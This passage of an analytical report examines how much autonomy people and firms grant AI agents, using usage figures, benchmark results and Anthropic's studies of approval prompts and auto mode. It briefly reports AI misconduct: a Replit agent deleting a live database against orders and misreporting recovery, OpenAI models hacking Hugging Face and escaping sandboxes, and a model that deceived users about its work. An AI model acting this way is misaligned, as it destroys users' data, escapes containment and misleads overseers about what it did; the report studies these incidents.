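*ReportBench* (2025) tested OpenAI's and Google's tools on the topics of academic survey articles. It compared the references in their reports with a standard list, and checked whether each cited statement matched its source and whether uncited statements were accurate.

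| | OpenAI | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Cited statements per report | 9.9 | 32.4 |
| Cited statements that matched the source | 79% | 73% |
| Uncited statements per report | 38.9 | 49.6 |
| Uncited statements that were accurate | 96% | 92% |
| References that were on the standard list | 38.5% | 14.5% |

On these averages, an OpenAI report would contain about two citations that did not match their source and one or two inaccurate uncited statements. A Gemini report would contain about nine mismatched citations and four inaccurate statements. Most of each report was sound, but the reader would not know which parts weren't. OpenAI had acknowledged at launch that the model often failed to convey uncertainty. It had also promised that the tool could cite each claim, yet about four fifths of the statements in its reports had no citation.

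Newer tests still show the problem. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), between 39% and 59% of claims passed a fact check when the agent used an OpenAI model, compared with 77% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Models that produced more citations tended to be less accurate. DRACO, another 2026 test, used 100 tasks taken from real use of Perplexity in ten subject areas. The best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. OpenAI's tool now runs on newer models by default, which may do better.

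A product's results depend heavily on the test. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) found that Perplexity's tool cited sources more accurately than OpenAI's or Google's. Three months later, *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that 97.5% of the statements in Perplexity's deep-research reports were unsupported, compared with 53.6% for Gemini and 12.5% for GPT-5. Perplexity may have changed its product in between, but the two tests also measured different things. A report that makes 100 statements and cites sources for only five, all correctly, would have perfect citation accuracy even though 95 of its statements had no support. Buyers would have struggled to tell which tool was most reliable.

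### Delegated labour and delegated authority

People delegate labour when they hand over work and judge the result themselves. If they let the system act on the result, they also delegate authority. Someone who asks for a report on the best commuter bike, one of OpenAI's examples, delegates the labour of comparing bikes. If they let an agent order the bike it recommends, they also delegate authority over their money.

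OpenAI made much the same distinction at launch, when it contrasted deep research, which investigates, with Operator, which acts, and it has kept to that distinction since. At launch, deep research could read only the open web and files that the user uploaded. *Deep research in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page current in late November 2026, says that the tool can also read from connected applications such as Google Drive but does not use their write actions, which would let it make changes. OpenAI originally promoted the tool as doing the job from a single prompt, but users can now edit a proposed plan before the research begins and interrupt the research at any point.

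For many purchases, the research takes much longer than placing the order. Suppose choosing a washing machine takes three hours and ordering it takes five minutes. A tool that does the research and leaves the buyer with 20 minutes of reading cuts the total from 185 minutes to 25. An agent that also places the order saves only five more minutes unless the buyer skips the report too, and it could order a machine that doesn't fit the kitchen. Gwern's argument about human bottlenecks therefore gives much stronger support for delegating the research than for delegating the purchase.

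If deep-research tools spread because customers wanted them, this is evidence that customers want AI to do work for them, but not that they want to give it authority to act on their behalf. Comet's early users showed a similar preference, often asking their browser agent only for information.

The distinction is less clear when people trust a report without checking it. The tool selects which sources to open, which ones it relies on and what to leave out. Someone who buys the first bike on its list has left most of the decision to the tool, even though they place the order themselves. How often this happens is unknown, but if it is common, deep-research tools influence what people do more than their lack of write access suggests.

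### Are they just search engines with more steps?

A sceptic could object that deep research is only a longer web search. Both take a question and return information with links, and neither acts on the answer. OpenAI presents search and deep research as a choice between speed and thoroughness. If that is the only difference, the spread of these tools shows that people like better search results and has no bearing on whether markets reward autonomy.

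But with a search engine, the user reads the results and decides what to look for next. A deep-research tool makes that decision itself, perhaps dozens of times, while the user does something else. This increases the length of unattended work, one of the four dimensions of autonomy.

OpenAI's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, give some idea of how much those decisions matter. The lightweight version of deep research, built on o4-mini, scored 45.6%, while the ordinary o4-mini scored 28.3% with a browser and the ability to run code. Both could search the web, so the difference probably came from how well they used what they found. The gap was much smaller for the larger o3 model. Deep research scored 51.5%, and o3 with the same tools scored 49.7%. A strong general model could apparently do most of what the specialised product did, which may help explain why rivals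 copied it so easily.

More steps do not always make an answer more reliable. *DeepTRACE* found that between 23% and 47% of statements from the ordinary AI search engines of Perplexity and You.com were unsupported, a far smaller share than in Perplexity's deep-research reports. A customer who switched from Perplexity's search to its deep research would have delegated more of the work but, by this measure, had more to check.

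## Did general-purpose agents recover in 2026?

ChatGPT agent lost most of its weekly users in late 2025, but OpenAI kept building agents for people who don't write software. By late September 2026, it reported more than 35 million weekly users for its agents, nearly nine times as many as ChatGPT agent had in its best week. The figures aren't directly comparable because the newer one includes Codex, a coding agent. The 2026 agents worked largely on their users' files and messages, whereas ChatGPT agent relied on its own web browser.

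### What the new agents could do without asking

Not every general-purpose agent struggled in 2025. A Chinese-founded start-up released Manus that March. The agent works on a cloud virtual machine, where it can browse, run code and write files without asking about each step. In December 2025 the company claimed annualised revenue above $100 million, and Meta agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion or more. Chinese regulators began reviewing the sale the next month. The price reflects Meta's expectations for agents, but the revenue suggests that some customers were willing to pay for a general-purpose agent while ChatGPT agent was losing users.

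Anthropic previewed Claude Cowork in January 2026. *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, an article by 董 on a Chinese financial news site, says Cowork grew out of customers using Claude Code for jobs other than programming. Cowork can read, edit and create files in a folder the user chooses. Anthropic designed it to ask before significant actions but warned that it could still delete files if it misunderstood an instruction.

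OpenClaw, which became popular early in 2026, is a free program that people install on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. It can run commands and start itself at intervals to check for tasks. Its owner decides how much it can do without permission, and can give it access to almost everything on the machine.

Office workers were also adopting Codex, although OpenAI had built it for programmers. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that the office workers mainly used it to make reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. It may have appealed to them partly because it could combine material from different programs. According to Axios, OpenAI argued that earlier office software left people with huge numbers of files and messages, each stuck in the program that produced it.

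In July OpenAI released an agent called ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) says it divides a project into smaller steps and completes them independently, for hours if necessary. A marketing manager could ask it to turn customer research into a campaign brief, make adverts from the brief and adapt them for several countries. The user decides what it can access, when it should check in and which actions need approval. OpenAI also has its models review important actions in connected applications before they happen, so the user doesn't have to do all the checking.

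ChatGPT Work can start a task at a set time or in response to an event. In one of OpenAI's examples, it turns new messages from Slack and Microsoft Teams into updated slides and tells the team about important changes while the user is away. But the user set up that task in advance.

Dots, which OpenAI introduced at its DevDay conference on 29 September, also look for things to do. *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (Shivam, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a dot saw from its user's calendar that they would be working through dinner and suggested meals for delivery, with prices. At launch, dots had read-only access to connected applications when doing background research, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Unveils Always-On 'Dots' Agents, Cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol Model At DevDay 2026* (2026). Users could set rules for what else a dot did alone, but they always had to do certain sensitive tasks themselves,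 such as changing a password.

By December, dots could also, with permission, sign in to websites using stored passwords and pay through ChatGPT Wallet, a payment service for American subscribers. Mediasat reports that the user still confirms every payment. A dot can notice that its user needs dinner, choose a restaurant and fill the basket unprompted, but it can't pay without the user's approval.

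Casey Newton, the journalist behind Platformer, tried a dot on his own work and was impressed. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), the dot declined a radio request that clashed with his schedule and drafted an email to a lawyer. It also helped fill in an insurance document by finding his lease, researching city websites and checking budgets. Newton could correct a mistake in the draft or the form before sending it, but if the dot had misread his calendar, he might have lost the radio appearance.

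### How many people used them

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) reported on 21 July that Codex and ChatGPT Work together had passed 10 million weekly users less than two weeks after ChatGPT Work came out. Ten weeks later, at DevDay, OpenAI gave a figure of more than 35 million, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Arutz Sheva's *OpenAI משנה כיוון* (2026) attributes a similar number to Reuters.

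OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), the company's summary of the conference, puts ChatGPT at 1.2 billion users. The two agents therefore had about 3% as many weekly users as ChatGPT, up from about 1% in July, when ChatGPT had a billion users, according to Sina. That is fast growth, but the great majority of weekly ChatGPT users used neither agent.

The agent figures are OpenAI's own estimates, and nobody outside the company has audited them. The Next Web notes that they don't count paying customers or the number of agents people ran. The counts between the main announcements are also ambiguous. The Next Web reports 8 million for Codex in mid-July, while 董 reports the same number as the total for Codex and ChatGPT Work.

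OpenAI hasn't published separate totals for September. About a fifth of Codex users were office workers in June. If the same share applied to the 35 million users in September, a rough estimate is that 7 million people were using the agents for office work, more than ChatGPT agent's peak of 4 million. The actual share was probably higher, because ChatGPT Work was aimed at office workers. The number would be below ChatGPT agent's peak only if the share had dropped below about 11%.

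Use of ChatGPT agent peaked around its launch, whereas the combined total for the newer products, Codex and ChatGPT Work, was still rising almost twelve weeks after ChatGPT Work came out.

But with an audience as large as ChatGPT's, a product's weekly total can rise quickly even if many people try it and leave. If all 10 million July users stayed and half of those who arrived later left, OpenAI would have needed 50 million newcomers to reach 35 million weekly users by late September. Those newcomers would equal about one in 24 of ChatGPT's weekly users.

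OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many people use dots. It says that using a dot didn't count toward eligible customers' allowances for the first month. Even a large user count from that month would have been hard to interpret, since those customers could try a dot without giving up any other use.

Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, an engineering lead at OpenAI, who wrote in November that he was seeing "a lot more positives" about the dots' initiative after many improvements. This is a small clue that customers' early reactions were less favourable, though he gave no figures. When OpenAI extended dots to its $20 plan, Engadget reported that the company also planned a new activity view, which would make dots easier to supervise by showing what a dot was doing and letting its user stop a task.

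### What changed after ChatGPT agent

OpenAI had already launched an agent for office work in 2025. Its *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggested requests such as a briefing on upcoming client meetings and a slide deck comparing three competitors. OpenAI admitted that the slides could look rough at launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks*. The table compares that agent with its successors.

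| | ChatGPT agent, 2025 | ChatGPT Work, July 2026 | Dots, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a task | A request or a schedule | A request, a schedule or an event | A goal, or something the dot notices |
| Where it works | A virtual computer with a browser | The cloud or the user's own computer | A cloud computer, with an optional link to the user's own |
| Consequential actions | User confirms; some emails need supervision; bank transfers blocked | User chooses which need approval | User sets rules but must confirm every payment |
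| Who can use it | Paying customers | Paying customers; on desktop, everyone | Paying customers |
| Limit on use | 40 requests a month on most plans | An allowance shared with Codex; larger tasks use more | Daily caps that OpenAI has not disclosed |

Better models are one obvious explanation for the growth. ChatGPT Work launched on the same day as GPT-5.6, the model behind it, and use of OpenAI's agents rose to about 2.5 times its earlier level over the following week. Weekly users rose from a little over 5 million to about 8 million over roughly the same period, a factor of 1.6, so the average user must have been doing about one and a half times as much as before.

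A better model could have caused this, but OpenAI had also temporarily removed a cap on how much subscribers could use the agents in a five-hour period, and it reset their usage limits to encourage them to explore the model. Someone who had often reached the cap could have doubled their use that week without preferring the new model.

The agents also gained better access to their users' files. On a desktop computer, ChatGPT Work can open local files and operate other programs in the background. OpenAI reports that its finance staff used it to find data, reconcile it in spreadsheets and prepare slides, cutting month-end closing and forecasting from days to hours. This is the company's account of its own product, but the example shows why access matters. An employee with figures in six spreadsheets no longer has to gather them before the agent can begin. Working with local files also avoids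 the obstacle agents face on Amazon, which tries to keep them out.

OpenAI also made the agents easier to find and understand. It put ChatGPT Work beside ordinary chat in the new desktop app and gave it a clearer name than "ChatGPT agent". It merged the Codex app into the same program, so existing Codex users received ChatGPT Work through an update. Even people on the free plan could use both agents on a desktop computer.

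The defaults also changed for large companies. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT agent was off until an administrator enabled it. Dots were also off at first, but by December OpenAI had switched them on by default and was letting these companies use them at no extra cost until 13 January 2027. An employee could then start using a dot even if no one at the company had decided to offer it.

Usage limits had also changed. Every request to ChatGPT agent, however small, had counted equally toward the monthly quota. In ChatGPT Work, small jobs use less of the allowance than large ones, so users can try a quick task without using much of it. In October, OpenAI doubled the Work and Codex allowance on two of its most expensive plans. Competition also pushed up limits at Anthropic, which raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% within hours of OpenAI announcing that it had passed 7 million users.

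So many changes happened together that the totals can't show how much each one contributed. Agents did become more autonomous in some ways, particularly in how long they worked unattended, their access to files and, with dots, how much initiative they took. Their permission to spend money changed much less, since dots still asked before every payment.

### Did buyers change their minds, or did OpenAI reach more of them?

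ChatGPT agent may have failed because it was considerably worse than the alternative, which is the exception Gwern allows. If so, people should have wanted a similar product once it worked. The growth in 2026 fits this prediction, but it could also have happened because OpenAI put an agent in front of far more people.

The most useful evidence comes from before July, when OpenAI had not yet put Codex in the main ChatGPT app and distribution was a weaker explanation for its growth. By June about a million office workers were using Codex every week, and their numbers were growing more than three times as fast as those of developers. They were using a product made for programmers to help with spreadsheets and reports, which suggests that they wanted an agent enough to put up with some inconvenience. Codex did have a famous company behind it, however, and the desktop app that OpenAI released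 in February made it easier to use.

Cowork's history is similar, since Anthropic's customers were using a coding agent for other work before the company made a product for them. OpenClaw's users had to install it themselves, and no large company put it in an app they already had. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) introduces dots by comparing them to OpenClaw and to agents from other companies. People had therefore wanted this kind of agent before OpenAI offered its own version.

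These early users were probably more interested in AI than the average office worker, since they were willing to install OpenClaw or use a coding tool to work on a budget. Their enthusiasm shows that some demand existed, but not that it extended to 35 million people.

Distribution probably contributed more after July. 董 writes that combining the products in one app greatly lowered the barrier to using them. In *The work now within reach*, OpenAI's finance chief cites a related advantage, that the company's reach gives new capabilities "a direct route to customers through products they already use".

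But ChatGPT agent was available directly to 35 million paying customers, and most of those who tried it soon stopped using it. Good placement can persuade people to try an agent but can't make them find it useful. OpenAI has not published the share of people who kept using the new agents after trying them. A much larger share than before would be good evidence that the products had improved.

It is harder to tell whether the same buyers changed their minds. Even if all 4 million people who used ChatGPT agent in its best week had returned, they would have been only about 11% of September's total of 35 million, so most of the 35 million hadn't used ChatGPT agent that week. Some may have avoided it because it was unreliable, which would fit Gwern's exception. Others may not have heard of it, or may not have been able to use it because they didn't pay for ChatGPT.

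OpenAI could separate demand for dots from the effect of their placement in two ways. It could compare how much the same companies used dots before and after it switched them on by default. It also tested dots on a small number of $20 subscribers in November. If it chose them at random, and some had to look for the dot while others found it on their home screen, the difference in later use would show how much placement mattered. It could also follow both groups for several months to see whether they kept using it.

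### Did publicised failures reduce use?

Some agents did their users serious harm. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, an online programming service. He had told it to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted his live database and then wrongly reported that he couldn't restore it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly. The company began separating test databases from live ones, so that an agent experimenting with an app couldn't destroy real records, and promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Replit had reported about $100 million in annualised revenue in June, and by September it reported about $150 million.

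Replit kept growing after the incident, although nobody knows how fast it would have grown otherwise. The company evidently thought customers cared about the risk of losing a database, because it changed the product within days. Customers who joined in September were buying an agent with a new safeguard, so the growth doesn't show that customers accepted that risk.

Security problems led some technology companies to forbid their employees to run OpenClaw on work computers. An OpenClaw agent could have access to its owner's email, files and passwords, and researchers found that attackers had uploaded malicious add-ons to its public library soon after OpenClaw became popular. The project began scanning add-ons for malware. The bans are good evidence that certain buyers will refuse a very autonomous agent if it seems unsafe, although individuals could still install OpenClaw at home.

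Dots came with restrictions that OpenClaw owners would have had to set up themselves. A dot has its own cloud computer, so it can work without access to its user's machine. When OpenAI began letting customers text their dots in October, it limited each dot to exchanging texts with its own user. Strangers therefore can't text it instructions, though a hostile email or web page might still contain some.

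In 2026 agents also caused harm while their makers were testing them. According to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later admitted to several other incidents in which its systems had escaped their restricted environments, including one in which agents targeted a US Securities and Exchange Commission website.

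The reported number of people using OpenAI's agents more than tripled between 21 July and DevDay, while these disclosures were coming out. The total might have grown even faster without the disclosures, so the increase doesn't show that customers didn't care about them. Even if the disclosures had kept 5 million people away, OpenAI would still have reported a large increase.

Customers can also react without leaving. A worried user might stop connecting their email, require approval for more actions or give the agent only unimportant jobs, and still count as one weekly user. A company that had planned to buy access for 10,000 employees might start with 500, and that decision wouldn't be visible in OpenAI's total either. Many people may not have known about the incidents, particularly those who found ChatGPT Work in an app they already used.

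Some informed customers may reasonably have thought the incidents had little to do with their own risk, because a model in a hacking test has different instructions and tools from an agent preparing slides. The incidents could still be evidence that the underlying models might ignore limits elsewhere, but a customer who had used ChatGPT Work for weeks without trouble would also have some evidence that their own risk was low.

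Another reason not to expect much effect on sales is that the attack by OpenAI's agents harmed another company, Hugging Face, rather than OpenAI's customers. When Replit's agent deleted a customer's database, other customers had reason to worry about their own data. But someone using ChatGPT Work for a budget lost nothing in the Hugging Face attack and would still get the same budget.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to punish unsafe products more effectively when people can trace the harm to its source. People could do so here because OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. But knowing the source gives customers a reason to leave only if the harm affects them or they care about the victims. Otherwise, pressure to prevent the harm has to come from elsewhere, such as lawsuits, regulation or the company's own staff.

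The day before DevDay, OpenAI announced that it was cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra over a fault that could have hurt customers. Newsroom America reports that in testing, the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. An agent that falsely claims to have paid an invoice or reviewed a contract can do more damage than one that admits it failed, because its user has no reason to check. At DevDay, Altman and other executives took pains to reassure people that dots would run on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considered much better aligned. They evidently expected customers to care about honesty, but customers never had the chance to reject the more deceptive model because OpenAI withheld it.

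## How much autonomy do users and firms grant?

OpenAI's agents have more than 35 million weekly users, but that total includes both people who leave an agent alone for hours and people who approve every step. A product's design is also an unreliable guide to how much autonomy users grant. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which documents the controls on 30 widely used agents, gives Perplexity's Comet browser its highest autonomy rating, yet Comet's early users often asked it only to find or summarise something.

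Session records are better evidence, but usually only the company that runs an agent has them. Anthropic published detailed figures in its February 2026 study of autonomy. The company sells the agents it studied, and its model Claude classified the sessions because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them.

### How long agents work between human inputs

The study uses data from Claude Code and from Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build their own agents on Claude. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but it sees only individual tool calls through the API and cannot link them into sessions. Only the Claude Code data can therefore show how long an agent works alone.

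Anthropic timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January.

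Very few people would notice a change in the longest 0.1% of turns. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical session has about four turns, so a turn that long would occur about once in 250 sessions. Turn length stayed about the same at nearly every percentile below the 99th.

The median can stay stable even when individual users change their behaviour. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and new users tend to give the agent less freedom, so their short turns could have offset longer ones from existing users. Anthropic thinks the new users may also explain part of the January dip, along with people returning from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

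### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share was over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. If a session has four turns and interruptions are independent, the chance of at least one interruption rises from about 19% to 31%.

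Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. A beginner who approves each action has little need to interrupt, because they can reject a bad step before it happens. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when it goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct Claude or supply technical context it lacked, which fits this account. But Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also bring harder jobs that need more correction. Some beginners may also not have found the auto-approve setting.

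The experienced group is also very unusual. The figures cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

People who use an agent that much may have trusted it from the start. Suppose a fifth of new users always auto-approve everything and the rest never do. If the trusting users are three times as likely to reach 750 sessions, the share who auto-approve would rise from 20% of new users to 43% of those who reach 750 sessions, even though nobody had come to trust the agent more. The published curve pools everyone who had reached a given number of sessions, so it cannot separate this effect from a real change of habits, but following the same people over time could.

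### Could the models have handled more?

Anthropic believes its models could handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". It offers three pieces of evidence, but each has another plausible explanation.

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could do software tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. But as Anthropic points out, METR's figure is human working time, not the model's. A model might finish a five-hour job in half an hour. *Defining AI Agents* makes a related criticism, that autonomy research mostly relies on capability benchmarks when it should measure how much user involvement an agent requests.

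METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate, far below the 90% needed to make skipping a half-hour review worthwhile in the earlier example. When an agent fails this often, it makes sense for a programmer to supervise it closely.

Anthropic also notes that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, with no jump when a new model came out. This is some evidence that capability alone doesn't determine how long Claude works, but better models could also produce a gradual rise, because customers don't all learn what a new model can do on the day it appears. The dip in January is stronger evidence, since the models had not become worse.

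The third piece of evidence comes from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff gave the agent more freedom and got better results, but this would also have happened if they had been right to supervise it closely in August and intervened less as it became more reliable.

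Many turns are short for reasons unrelated to trust. An agent that corrects a spelling mistake finishes in seconds, even if its user would have let it run for an hour. Claude also stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and another 11% of stops were requests for approval. Probably only some of these questions were useful. Both the model's training and the user's caution limit its autonomy.

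### Control over plans and control over commands

Approval prompts provide better evidence of an overhang. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

Most of the commands were probably safe, so users who approved a high share of them were not necessarily careless. But Anthropic suspects that many people approve commands without reading them, and it ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

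The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real customers. Anthropic was also promoting an automatic replacement for the prompts. Still, the results suggest that users who approve every command may in practice give the agent nearly as much freedom as those who turn the prompts off.

Many customers had reduced the number of permission prompts they saw. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking, and 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. These figures measure something slightly different from the February study's auto-approve rate, so they can't be used to extend its trend.

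Customers kept much more control over the agent's goals. For the study of expertise, Anthropic examined about 400,000 interactive sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to itself. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. In the example of the online shop whose discount fails at exactly $100, the programmer would decide that such orders should get the discount, and Claude would decide which line to edit.

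The agent took about ten actions per instruction. It took about eight when users made most of the execution decisions and 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

People who knew more about the task also got more work out of each instruction. Sessions that Claude rated as expert had about 12 actions per instruction, compared with five for novices. Most of this gap disappears when Anthropic adjusts for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model. Each step up the five-point expertise scale then adds about 9% to the number of actions per instruction, so an expert's instruction would produce about 41% more actions than a novice's, instead of 140% more. The February comparison between new and experienced users might shrink in the same way, since its published curves lack these adjustments.

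### A new default

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a separate program checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. Claude then looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for approval. Anthropic kept the mode optional for Enterprise customers at first so administrators could review the change. In late October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

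Auto mode increases autonomy because the agent does more between human inputs, even though software still checks its actions. It also makes later figures harder to interpret. People tend to keep the settings they are given, so use of auto-approve will now rise even if trust does not. In the terms of the Price equation, this is a change within a product, which can happen without any product gaining customers from another.

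There is reasonably good evidence, however, that customers wanted the change. They and Anthropic's programmers had been writing their own rules and bypassing the prompts for months before Anthropic changed the default. Willison, who interviewed two members of the Claude Code team in the summer, quotes their estimate that "almost every single person" at the company uses auto mode.

### Agents that other companies build

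In the February study, Anthropic had Claude assess 998,481 tool calls made by agents built on its API. About 80% seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls.

The 73% figure is probably too high. When Anthropic checked the method by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found that no person was involved, but it sometimes detected a person who wasn't there. A conversation can contain words from someone who isn't directing the agent, such as the writer of a message it is moderating. On the other hand, a company might have an employee review the finished work in a system that Anthropic cannot see.

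A person seemed to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Calls with no apparent human involvement were therefore about two and a half times as common on the complex tasks. This may be because people can consider each step when they have three to approve, but few would want to approve 300.

The most autonomous activities were not generally the most dangerous. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Companies may be cautious where mistakes matter most, but some of the riskiest tool calls came from security tests, and Anthropic cannot always tell simulated actions from real ones.

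Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls. That figure overstates its share of agents, because an agent that makes 200 calls to repair a program counts a hundred times as much as one that makes two calls to send a reminder. The concentration in software also makes the averages less informative about other work. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, whereas checking a legal or medical answer may require as much expertise as writing it. Anthropic says the effort of checking could slow the growth of trust in those fields, but it leaves open whether they will follow software.

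### Delegation and collaboration in the Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, covers a much wider range of work. It divides conversations into automation, where the user hands over a task with little further input, and augmentation, where the user works on the task with Claude, checks their own work or learns something. Asking for a translation counts as automation, and so does asking for an email and then telling Claude to make it more casual.

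Early editions showed users delegating more. The share of conversations in which the user handed over a complete task rose from 27% to 39% by the September 2025 edition. In that edition, Anthropic classified 77% of business use through the API as automation, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai, its chat website.

The trend then stopped. Augmentation on Claude.ai was 52% in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Anthropic (2026) also reported a sharp fall in automation through the API, based on data from 5 to 12 February. PPC Land attributes this to a change in how workflows are classified. Coding had also moved from Claude.ai to Claude Code, whose calls made up a large share of the API sample. Measured automation therefore fell while people were adopting a more autonomous product.

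A different measure in the same February data moved the other way. The rating of how much autonomy users give Claude, which Anthropic (2026) introduced in the January edition, rose on Claude.ai between November and February. The direction of the trend in ordinary conversations therefore depends on which measure is used, and both changes were small.

Experience also had a different effect in chat than in Claude Code. People who had joined Claude at least six months earlier were more likely to work through a task with it and less likely to hand it over. They were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, or about 3 when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task. As with Claude Code, people who had a bad experience may have left before they counted as long-standing users. But the result is a reason to doubt that more experience always leads to more delegation.

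In its June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) rated Claude's autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5 and found it 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork combined. About a third of the difference arose because people used the products to make different things, and the rest because they delegated more of the same kind of work to Claude Code. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork, but only one human instruction in Claude Code.

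Among conversations that used Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, the gap was still 0.26 points. This supports Anthropic's idea of an overhang better than the comparison with METR does, because people gave similar models different amounts of freedom in different products. But people may choose Claude Code for the articles they don't want to discuss, and the rating does not measure the quality of those articles. Cowork is itself an agent, so grouping it with chat probably understates the difference between agents and chat.

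### What firms report

Surveys of firms cover more than one company's customers but rely on self-reports. Between 28 July and 29 October 2025, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed people who build agents. Of 306 valid responses, 86 described an agent in production or a pilot, and the researchers also studied 20 cases in depth. Anthropic summarises the paper as finding that production agents tend to be simple and supervised by people. The researchers recruited respondents through AI events and professional networks, where enthusiasts are probably common, so average firms may have been even more cautious.

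A 2026 Dynatrace survey of large enterprises suggests that close supervision continued. It found that people verify 69% of agents' decisions and that about half of agent projects are still pilots or proofs of concept, according to *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026). Dynatrace sells software for monitoring computer systems, so it benefits when companies worry about oversight. The 69% is close to Anthropic's 73% for API calls, but this may be a coincidence, since the first figure comes from a survey of companies and the second from a model's assessment of individual actions.

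Some firms may limit autonomy because their work isn't organised for it, even if they trust the agent. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI. Such reorganisation takes much longer than buying a subscription.

Anthropic gives its own agents an unusual amount of autonomy. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 the agents its employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so they could not have checked all of it. According to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and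 development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

Those agents still depended heavily on people. BusinessToday's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that they spent around 80% of session time waiting for human input. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the same figure as the share of delays caused by such waiting, which is a weaker claim. If BusinessToday is right and the six hours include waiting, the agents were active for only about 1.2 hours per employee hour.

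This looks like the bottleneck in Gwern's argument. If a person accounts for 80% of the time, an infinitely fast agent would speed up the session by only a quarter, while removing the wait for the person would make it five times as fast. But *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that the company's report does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little compared with an idle employee, and someone with six agents can work with one while the other five wait. Setting up, directing and supervising AI also grew from 10% of employees' interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

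### Is granted autonomy rising, and is it high?

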